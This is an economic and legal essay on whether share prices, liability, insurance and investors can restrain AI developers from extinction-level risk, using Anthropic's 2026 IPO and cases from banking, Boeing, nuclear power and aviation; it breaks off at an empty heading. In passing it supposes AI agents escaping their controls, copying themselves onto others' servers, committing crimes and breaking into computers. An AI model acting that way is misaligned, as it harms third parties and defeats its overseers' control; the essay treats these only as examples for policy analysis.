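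## Do share prices register the risk of extinction?

Shareholders can restrain a company without voting. If they pay less for its shares because they fear what it might do, its managers will find it harder to raise money, and the shares those managers own will lose value. This can work well for many dangers, but it works badly for extinction because of how investors value payments that may never arrive.

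### A future with nobody in it

Someone who buys a share pays today for money that may come later, and how much she values that money depends on the future in which it comes. A dollar is worth more to her in a slump, when she has lost her job, than in a boom. To find the price of a share, economists list the possible futures. For each one, they multiply its probability by the payment and by the value today of a dollar received in that future, and then they add up the results. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write this as

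V = E[M × Y],

where V is the price, Y is the payment, M is the value today of a dollar received in a particular future, and E stands for expected value.

In a future without people, M is zero. A fully automated steel company might still make a profit, so Y could be large, but human investors would pay nothing today for money that arrives after everyone is dead.

Suppose that a share in a careful AI company would be worth $100 if extinction were impossible, a share in a reckless one $110 and a government bond $50. Now add a 5 percent chance that humanity dies out before any of them pays:

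| | Careful company | Reckless company | Government bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction risk | $100 | $110 | $50 |
| 5% extinction risk | $95 | $104.50 | $47.50 |

A 5 percent chance of extinction lowers every share price by 5 percent, so the reckless company's share is still worth 10 percent more than the careful one's, even if the reckless company creates all of the danger. An investor who sold the reckless company's shares and bought the careful company's would still have a 5 percent chance of getting nothing.

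The managers of the reckless company have some reason to care, since their share price has fallen too. If recklessness had raised profits by only 3 percent, a share would now be worth $97.85, less than the $100 it would be worth if they had been careful and the risk had vanished. But a board that compared the company with its rivals wouldn't notice the loss, because the rivals' shares would have fallen by the same percentage.

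A survivable disaster affects prices differently. Suppose the reckless company has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that bankrupts it but leaves other companies unharmed. Its share falls to $104.50, while the careful company's stays at $100. At 10 percent, the reckless company's share is worth $99, and investors will pay more for the careful company's. In practice, the careful company might gain its rival's customers or suffer under new rules for the whole industry. The government bond might become more valuable because frightened investors want something safe.

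According to thezvi, rating agencies put Anthropic's bonds one notch below investment grade, and some of its debt yields about 8.5 percent. Lenders charge Anthropic more interest than they charge the US government because the company might fail while the government keeps paying. The risk of extinction gives them no reason to widen that gap, since neither borrower would pay.

### Where the risk could show

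If extinction risk lowers the price of everything that pays in the future, it should raise interest rates. People have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see, so borrowers have to offer them more. Suppose investors pay $97.09 for a government promise of $100 in a year, which earns them 3 percent. With a 5 percent chance of extinction during the year, they would pay only $92.23, and would earn about 8.4 percent if they survived.

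Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this idea into a way of reading investors' beliefs about AI. In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues gave the basic formula as

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the rate of economic growth, and σ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time. In simple models σ equals γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it.

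If σ is 1 and ρ is 1 percent, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the rate would rise to 31 percent, because people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save. An annual extinction risk of 5 percent would raise ρ, and therefore the interest rate, by about five percentage points. High real rates could mean that investors expect either rapid growth or extinction, and low rates would suggest that they expect neither.

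Real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues published their post in January 2023. The rate on 30-year US government debt had ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and Britain had sold a 50-year bond at minus 2.4 percent in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center podcast interview recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates.

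The evidence for the growth part of the formula is reasonably good. Using forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and colleagues estimate that the real interest rate rises by about half a percentage point on average when the expected growth rate over ten years rises by one point. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so other influences matter far more in ordinary times.

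The argument about extinction has to rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, but they don't show that a threat to everyone affects interest rates.

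Surveys from the Cold War might have been more relevant, but Chow and colleagues describe them inconsistently. Their post says that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, while the later paper says that these people saved more. Many people would also have expected to survive such a war, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about extinction.

### Why low rates don't prove that the risk is low

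A modest risk spread over decades would barely change interest rates. Under the pricing formula, a 25 percent chance of extinction in the next 30 years adds just under one percentage point to the annual yield on a 30-year bond, and a 10 percent chance adds about a third of a point. These are roughly the highest and lowest estimates that Growiec and Prettner attribute to Amodei, Musk and Altman. An ageing population could easily move rates by as much. If investors expected extinction within a few years, the effect would be much easier to detect, so low rates are better evidence against that belief than against the executives' estimates.

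Fear of a survivable disaster can also hide the effect of fear of extinction on interest rates. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI, or to live through a banking collapse, will save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Fear of extinction raises them, so if investors fear both, the two effects may roughly cancel out.

A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss one way this could matter. If AI creates new products that people badly want, people may keep valuing extra money as they get richer, and so keep saving, which would weaken the link between growth and interest rates. The prospect of extinction would still raise rates, because nobody could enjoy new products after it.

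Others doubt that people who expect doom would borrow and spend. A pessimist may plan for the futures in which she survives and has to repay her loans, just as a gambler with a bad hand often plays as if the right card will turn up, since her decisions make no difference otherwise. But her savings are useless to her in the futures in which she dies, and that affects how much she should save now. A saver who thinks she has an even chance of dying within a year can have a good dinner tonight but may not live to draw her pension, so she has a reason to spend a little more now. Hardly anyone has studied how many people act on that reason.

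Investors also can't correct this mistake in the usual way. If a market underestimates the chance of a drought, an investor can buy wheat cheaply and profit when the price rises. Chow and colleagues suggest a similar bet on rising interest rates, and estimate that at least $1 trillion is available in the market for US government debt if investors are wrong. But a bet on extinction pays only if other investors become worried early enough for the winner to spend the money, so an investor who expects the disaster to surprise everyone can't gain from it.

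Even the direction of AI's effect on interest rates is in dispute. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca argued that expecting transformative AI could raise rates well before it arrives. A year later, according to Andrews and Farboodi, he published a model in which AI speeds up growth but lowers the rate on safe bonds, because the gains go to people who own risky assets while those who buy safe bonds fall behind. Since both models are reasonable, the level of rates alone is limited evidence of what investors expect from AI.

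### What happens when a new model comes out

Changes in interest rates around AI news might be more revealing than the level of rates. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term bonds, the annual returns investors get by buying at the current price, fell around the releases. At some maturities the average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point, and it lasted about six weeks.

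They compared these changes with those around randomly chosen dates. Yields fell more within 15 trading days of a release than chance would easily explain, but the result was less certain over 30 days. They also used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, to split the releases into two groups. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and didn't clearly rise around the other 13.

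If investors had taken each impressive model as a sign that extinction was closer, yields should have risen. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", based on an earlier version of the study that covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi conclude almost the opposite, that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases move the price of bonds not directly related to AI.

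It is hard to believe that investors found each new AI model reassuring. In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the fall in yields would fit a drop of 0.098 percentage points per release in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, which means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.9 percent and then lose nearly all their fear, or hope, while AI improved rapidly. Andrews and Farboodi themselves treat the figure as a reason to look for other explanations.

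The paper also includes a test that uses the logic of the careful and reckless companies. Ordinary US government bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, while another kind, called TIPS, pays more if consumer prices rise. If an ordinary bond and a TIPS pay on the same date, a change in extinction risk moves both prices by the same percentage, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The ratio did change around the releases, at least for bonds with nine or more years to run. Changing beliefs about extinction or abundance therefore can't be the whole explanation, although they could be part of it.

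Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a more optimistic explanation. Faster growth would raise the government's tax revenue much more than its spending, so good news about AI makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation, because the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases. Another possibility is that AI enriches wealthy people who save much of what they gain, and their demand for safe bonds pushes yields down.

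In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fall after the release of closed models, which the developer keeps on its own computers, but rise after the release of open ones, which anyone can download. Yields might rise because investors think open models are more dangerous, or because they expect these models to spread the gains from AI more widely.

Share prices were even less informative. The S&P 500 index of large US companies and the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI developers, mostly moved no differently around the releases than around random dates. Chow and colleagues had warned against using share prices this way, because hopes of profit raise them while higher interest rates and fear of extinction lower them.

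Companies' spending shows that they hope for large profits from AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment, buildings and other long-lived assets in 2025, and that forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But a 5 percent chance of extinction would reduce the value of those profits by only 5 percent, so the spending doesn't show that the companies think the risk is zero.

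### Anthropic's share sale

In the autumn of 2026, investors had to decide what to pay for Anthropic while its chief executive, Amodei, was warning about its technology. On September 12 he called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI put off its own plans to sell shares. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, was unworried. "Anthropic will IPO. The market knows how to price risk," he wrote on X, according to Hindustan Times.

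John Coffee, an expert on securities law at Columbia Law School, told the newspaper that Anthropic would want to see how the shares of listed AI companies moved over the following days. He thought the company might reconsider the sale if the whole sector suffered, but that a modest fall wouldn't delay it for long. Anthropic went ahead two months later, so whatever happened to those shares didn't stop it.

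Even a steep fall would have been hard to interpret, because a slowdown means fewer orders for chipmakers whether or not anyone fears extinction. The article argued that a slowdown would do little harm to Anthropic, whose models were already good enough for most of its business customers, and might even help if it also held back the makers of cheap open models. It described politics as a greater danger, because public alarm about jobs, electricity bills and safety could lead governments to pause AI development or freeze data-centre construction. Investors can lose money that way without anyone dying, so they have good reason to consider this risk when choosing between AI shares and others.

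Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. According to The Tech Portal, the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold about 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion. The total of 1.127 billion shares when the sale closed presumably includes extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other technology companies agreed to invest another $26 billion. All six sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they may have wanted to keep a good customer as well as earn a return. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares for small investors.

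On November 18, the day Anthropic set its offering price, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The shares opened the next day at $111.50, 34 percent above that price, and traded at about $107 by midday in New York (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At the opening price, the company was worth more than $2 trillion.

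Nobody knows what buyers would have paid if they had thought extinction impossible, so the offering price doesn't show how likely they thought it was. The research firm Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share. If that estimate left out extinction, someone who agreed with it but put the risk at 10 percent would have paid about $83, which was the offering price. The match is almost certainly a coincidence, since companies often price their shares low to make sure they sell. Other analysts disagreed by far more than 10 percent, which would hide any discount for extinction. Melius Research expected the shares to reach $155 within two years, while New Constructs thought the whole company might be worth as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of its value at the offering price.

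Some buyers may have thought the risk was irrelevant to their choice of investments, and the pricing formula suggests they would have been right. The saver with $200,000 could have bought government bonds or shares in a supermarket chain instead, but extinction would have made those worthless too.

Buyers may also have taken the warning as legal boilerplate, since companies commonly list dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits. The passage in the prospectus is brief, which fits this explanation, but the explanation is less plausible for buyers who had followed the news in September, when Amodei and some of his researchers were giving similar warnings outside legal documents.

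The price can't show which of these beliefs was most common. A buyer who put the risk at zero and one who put it at 10 percent could both have preferred Anthropic's shares to other investments, for the same commercial reasons. The second buyer might have wanted to save less overall, but nobody could have seen that in one company's share price.

In September 2026, The Economist published an article, which Mint republished, identifying a growing group of investors who worry that AI will be extremely capable and deeply dangerous. It distinguished them from optimists, who expect AI to be lucrative, and sceptics, who don't. The worried investors could trade on some of the dangers the article mentioned, such as hacking and fraud. For example, they could buy shares in cybersecurity companies or bet against a developer whose models keep breaking into other people's systems. But no investment can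 pay them for correctly predicting human extinction.

Gerstner's claim is therefore reasonable for lawsuits, new regulation and accidents that a company might not survive, though investors often misjudge those too. But even investors who judged the probability of extinction correctly would have no financial reason to prefer a careful developer's shares to a reckless one's.

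## Has the threat of ruin made other industries careful, and could liability do so for AI?

Investors have a financial reason to prefer a careful developer when a disaster would bankrupt its reckless rival but everyone else would survive. Courts can strengthen that reason by ordering a company to pay for the harm it does to third parties. But no company can pay more than it has, and the worst AI accidents could cost far more than that.

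### Damages that a company can't pay

Lawyers call a person or company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full damages a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects behaviour. A man with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, since either would take everything he owns.

The same applies to a company with assets A that has a probability p of causing a larger loss L. Its victims' expected loss is p × L, but the company's is only p × A, so it gains at most p × A by removing the danger. Suppose a company with $1 billion has a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and a $50 million safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would prevent $100 million of expected harm but save the company only $10 million, so the company won't pay for it. Shavell adds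 that such companies may take on projects they should have left alone. An electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have, which gives it more reason to be careful. If the company had $3 billion, the measure would save it $30 million under strict liability, still too little to justify the cost. Under the negligence rule, the measure would save it $60 million, enough to justify the cost, because the company would escape the whole 2 percent risk of ruin. A company with only $1 billion would refuse the measure under either rule.

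*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that companies do behave this way. For companies with large assets, the problem arises only with catastrophes. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to its prospectus, as quoted by thezvi. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement was about 1 percent of the total, so it can pay for accidents of that size and has reason to avoid them.

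If an accident killed ten million people and courts valued each life at $13 million, a little below the US government's current figure, the damages would come to $130 trillion. That is more than world output in 2025, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $118 trillion. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay about 1 percent of the damages, and only if it could turn its full market value into cash. Most of that value rests on expected future profits, which the accident would probably destroy. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover a tenth of 1 percent of the damages, and its suppliers, to whom it has promised about $900 billion, would presumably seek some of that money too.

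Damages for the first 115,000 deaths would use up the whole $1.5 trillion, so the owners would pay nothing more for the other 9.9 million. After extinction, there would be no court to award damages. For a large enough disaster, then, the only legal threat to a company is ruin, and other industries offer some evidence of how well that threat works.

### Banks before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many regulators expected banks to control their own risks, because reckless lending would ruin the banks' shareholders. Alan Greenspan, who led the US central bank from 1987 to 2006, shared this view. In October 2008 he told a congressional committee that people who had relied on lenders' self-interest, himself included, were "in a state of shocked disbelief".

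Borrowing helps explain why self-interest failed. Imagine a bank with $100 of assets, funded by $97 of borrowing and $3 of shareholders' money. It considers a gamble that is equally likely to add $5 to its assets or take $5 away. If the gamble succeeds, the shareholders gain $5. If it fails, they lose $3, and the bank's lenders lose the other $2. The gamble is worth nothing on average, but the shareholders gain an average of $1. Lenders would normally object or charge more interest, but they have less reason to do so if they expect the government to rescue the bank.

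In a 2012 paper, the economists Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz compared the share returns of roughly 160 large banks from about 30 countries between July 2007 and December 2008. Among the banks with data on their boards, those with more shareholder-friendly boards had lower returns. This correlation doesn't prove that the boards caused the lower returns. Beltratti and Stulz thought these boards might have taken risks that looked good for shareholders at the time but turned out badly. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a company becomes safer when its managers pay more attention to its owners.

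Stulz also studied American bank executives with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach. The chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis, and they lost enormous sums. Banks whose chief executives had financial interests closer to those of shareholders did no better, and perhaps did worse. Many executives apparently had plenty to lose but didn't see the danger. But not all of them were ruined. Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the investment banks that collapsed, had taken out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008.

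The fear of extinction may restrain AI shareholders more than the fear of ruin restrained bankers, who risked their money and not their lives. But fear helps only if people recognise the disaster in time, and bankers had far more experience of bad loans than anyone has of dangerous AI.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing wanted its 737 MAX to fly so much like older 737s that airlines wouldn't have to pay for new simulator training for their pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training, which would have come to $300 million on an order of 300 aircraft. To make the MAX handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software that could push the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading, and left the software out of the pilots' manual.

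After the first crash, in October 2018, Boeing kept the MAX in service. After the second, in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded it, and American airlines couldn't fly it again for 20 months. Boeing put its costs at about $20 billion, not counting lost orders. In January 2021 it also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the US government. Airlines got $1.77 billion of that, the families of the dead got $500 million, and the remaining $244 million was a fine.

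Shareholders therefore bore most of the financial cost. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors brought to trial.

The shortcut cost Boeing many times what it could have saved, so it was a bad decision even judged only on profit. But nobody at Boeing knew in advance that the aircraft would crash. An executive comparing a $300 million saving with a possible $20 billion loss would have thought the shortcut profitable if the chance of that loss seemed lower than 1.5 percent. The shortcut would have looked even better if the executive expected shareholders to bear most of the loss.

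### Nuclear operators and their neighbours

In the 1950s, American companies were unwilling to build nuclear power stations if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers wouldn't cover the largest accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current version, an operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Altogether this provides about $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond it.

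Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident at roughly $200 billion, about twelve times what the American arrangement would provide. Capping liability weakens the incentive to take care, just as a shortage of assets does. Pooling the payments strengthens it, because a company that owns ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for a mistake at another company's reactor.

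American operators had an even stronger reason to worry about one another after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because another accident might have led the public to demand that every reactor close. That same year the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant. It shows the grades to the heads of the other companies, and the industry's own insurer considers them when setting premiums. When regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, the institute blamed the owner's management, and the two top executives soon left. *Hostages of Each Other*, a book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes this system.

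The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Government regulators had also become stricter after 1979, so the institute can't be credited with the whole decline. The profit motive may also have helped, because a closed reactor earns nothing. The economist Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety got worse when American states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold off reactors.

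Frontier developers resemble these operators in some ways. There are only a few of them, and Anthropic has warned investors that one company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation. But most American power companies served separate regions in 1979 and could share what they knew without losing customers. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its models might give away its lead.

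The Fukushima accident is the strongest evidence against the argument that shareholders who face ruin will make a company careful. Japanese law set no upper limit on an operator's liability, so the Tokyo Electric Power Company stood to lose everything. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which was protected only against waves of about 6 metres. The calculation was uncertain, and higher defences would have cost a great deal of money. Managers asked outside experts to study the question further and did not build higher defences in the meantime. A wave about as high as the engineers had calculated hit the plant in March 2011, and the state took control of the company the next year.

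### Why flying became safe

Commercial aviation is the best support for the idea that companies will protect themselves by protecting others. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague calculated that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Flying became about 39 times safer while airlines in the United States and Europe competed fiercely on price, so competition doesn't always make an industry reckless.

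Airlines have good commercial reasons to be careful. Everybody hears about a crash and knows which airline was involved, and customers can easily switch to another. After a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in 1996, regulators grounded the low-cost American airline for three months. The next year it merged with a smaller airline and took that airline's name. Pilots also share their passengers' danger, much as AI executives, according to the shareholder argument, share everyone else's. But a pilot can often see what is wrong and refuse to take off, while an AI executive has to judge a danger that experts can't agree on.

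Public institutions also made flying safer. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, regulators can ground a whole fleet, and American pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. No one can say how much of the improvement came from these institutions and how much from airlines' fear of losing customers. The 737 MAX suggests the institutions matter a great deal, because Boeing had kept regulators from understanding how powerful its software was.

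Aviation also had thousands of accidents to learn from, each small enough for the industry to survive. AI developers can learn the same way from agents that delete files or break into other companies' computers, but they couldn't learn from extinction.

### Damages for near misses

Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that developers pay for the risk of the worst disasters before they happen, because nobody can collect damages afterwards. Tort law lets people sue those who have injured them, even without a contract. Ordinary damages compensate the victim. Punitive damages come on top, and American courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil wants courts to award them after near misses, meaning accidents that did limited harm but could have been catastrophic.

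Suppose a developer releases an agent with a 10 percent chance of escaping its controls and doing $100 million of damage. The agent also has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people, an expected loss of $130 million if each life is valued at $13 million. Because the developer has only a one-in-ten chance of being sued over the smaller accident, the court would have to set punitive damages at $1.3 billion to make the developer's expected payment equal that loss. If courts did this reliably, the developer would have a financial reason to reduce the larger risk, even though nobody could sue after the catastrophe.

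As the risk rises, the damages soon exceed what any company could pay. If the chance of ten million deaths were 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would be $130 billion, nearly everything Anthropic had in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would mean damages of about $1 trillion. Weil therefore also wants developers to carry insurance, and more of it as their models become more dangerous, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him in February.

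His other reform is strict liability. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, who must pay for any injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. Shavell's result seems to favour negligence instead, because that rule makes care more attractive to companies that can't pay in full. But a victim who sues for negligence has to show which precaution the developer should have taken. That is hard when nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, and a developer could avoid liability by doing what its equally reckless rivals do.

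The main objection to the punitive damages is that developers would try to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. For example, a developer could block the particular tricks its agents had used to break into other computers and ignore why they kept trying. It would then pay for fewer accidents, but those accidents would no longer warn everyone else of the danger. Weil accepts that this could happen, and proposes that courts award the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

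That answer is sound in principle but would be hard to apply. A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen and decide which precautions would have prevented it. If one expert witness put the chance ten times as high as another, the damages would be ten times as high too. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, and in the example they are 13 times as high.

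In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that most of his critics doubt either the risk of an AI catastrophe or the political prospects of his plan. But some supporters of AI regulation, including Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, according to Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Weil replies that liability deals directly with the central problem of frontier AI. His argument is convincing for accidents that a developer can pay for, but his plan depends on insurance for larger ones.

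### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can overcome the judgment-proof problem because a company pays its premium before the accident, when it still has money. The company in the first example had $1 billion and a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident. If 2 percent were the annual risk, full cover would cost at least $200 million a year. The $50 million safety measure would halve the risk and cut the premium to $100 million, so the company would gain by paying for the measure every year.

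The company wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily because, as Shavell explains, most of the premium would pay for losses the company would otherwise leave to its victims. If the man with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium would go towards damages he couldn't have paid himself. The law therefore has to require the company to buy cover.

Compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful. If the insurer can't tell whether the company has adopted the safety measure, it will charge the same premium either way. The company will then save its $50 million, because the insurer will pay for any accident. Economists call this moral hazard. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to increase care when insurers can observe it and to reduce it when they can't. Compulsory insurance may also keep out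 small companies that can't afford the premiums.

Trout asks when insurers would do more good than harm in frontier AI. He works for an AI insurance company, which gives him an interest in the answer, though he says it didn't fund the research. He argues that insurers can add little where customers suffer the harm and already punish careless companies, but can add more where a rare catastrophe harms people who aren't customers. For example, a model might copy itself onto other companies' servers during testing and commit crimes there. Frontier developers may take too little care to prevent such accidents because they are racing for customers, each hopes to benefit from the others' safety research, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

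Insurers will correct these mistakes only if they inspect their customers and reward precautions. They can price each developer's cover separately, make the developer bear part of any loss, refuse to cover it unless it follows a safety code, or fund safety research. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in a crash. But insurers have also charged too little to win business, and some have helped customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

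For this reason, Trout advises against a broad rule that lets developers choose any insurer and any policy. He thinks the law should:

- require cover for catastrophes rather than routine accidents;
- encourage the industry to form one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it insures;
- forbid a developer to meet the requirement through an insurance company that only it owns.

The result would roughly resemble the nuclear industry's arrangements. If five developers each promised to contribute $100 billion after an accident, each would have a strong reason to inspect the others. Together they would provide $500 billion, less than half a percent of the $130 trillion in the earlier example.

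The most serious objection is that insurers may be unable to judge the risk or pay for it. In its prospectus, Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry has enough money and calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving". National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company might be unable to buy some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all, which could leave it with large uninsured losses. Its existing policies may not be enough if criminals misuse its models or the models behave in unexpected ways. Insurers are also writing broad exclusions for AI into their ordinary policies.

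Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover losses much smaller than those a worst-case AI disaster would cause. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that it did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that Anthropic has promised to compensate some others for certain losses without limit.

These are reasons to start with a limited amount of cover. Insurers sold policies against hacking before they understood it well, and a separate market for those policies developed later. If a law required $50 billion of cover, an insurer could lose up to that amount and would have a reason to inspect a developer's safety work. But it would have no financial reason to care about damage beyond that limit, just as a company has none to care about damages beyond its assets. It would also charge nothing for the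 risk of extinction, since it would never have to pay a claim. Insurance could still lower that risk if the precautions that prevent a $50 billion accident also made extinction less likely.

### Asking a court to stop development

In November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on a California law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the community at large, according to Hindustan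 Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

An order to stop avoids the judgment-proof problem because it takes effect before the accident and doesn't depend on how much money a company has. The groups also use the companies' own warnings against them, since a disclosure that protects a company from its investors is evidence that it knew of the danger. The complaint says the defendants "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

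The groups must first show that the companies have harmed them. California's law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and these groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. That argument might succeed, since the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. But a judge may hesitate to halt an industry because of a disaster that hasn't happened and that experts can't reliably predict.

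Even if the groups won, the order would bind only five companies. Other developers could continue and might overtake them, so the danger could persist elsewhere. Unlike a court in San Francisco, legislators could set rules for every company operating in the country, and governments could negotiate with one another.

Some states have asked for less sweeping orders. In September, as part of a lawsuit filed in June over harm to children, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building models that improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. These cases allege injuries that have already occurred, so they are easier to win, because a judge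 could rule on much of them without estimating the probability of extinction. But a judge who finds that ChatGPT harmed teenagers may see that as a reason to require better safeguards in ChatGPT, not to limit future models.

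## Could investors make AI developers safer, and would they want to?

Investors can change a company's behaviour without a court or an insurer because they own it. But they would have to want a developer to give up some profit for safety, and they would need enough votes or influence to make it do so.

### Owners of the whole economy

A universal owner is an investor, such as a large pension fund, that owns shares in nearly every company. Norway's oil fund comes close, with about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. When one company pushes a cost onto others, a universal owner pays part of that cost, so in theory it should want the company to stop.

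Take the month of testing that would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $50 million of damage, of which the developer would bear only $4 million. Suppose another $30 million would fall on other listed companies. A fund that owns 1 percent of the developer and of each of those companies would lose $100,000 on the test but avoid $340,000 of damage, so it should want the test even if the developer's managers don't. The fund has no financial reason to count the remaining $16 million, which would fall on people outside the stock market.

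A universal owner also gains less from a race, because one developer's new customers are often another's lost ones. In the nine-round race that Fernández Domingos and Han used, a company with a safe rival gains by being reckless until the chance of ruin reaches 51.5 percent. An investor with equal stakes in both companies would want both to be safe once that chance exceeds about 13 percent, because two safe companies earn a total of 118, while two reckless ones earn 136 if neither fails.

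Many people already hold overlapping stakes like these. According to The Tech Portal, Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offering price. Anyone with shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, therefore owns part of two competing frontier developers.

### How much risk a diversified owner would accept

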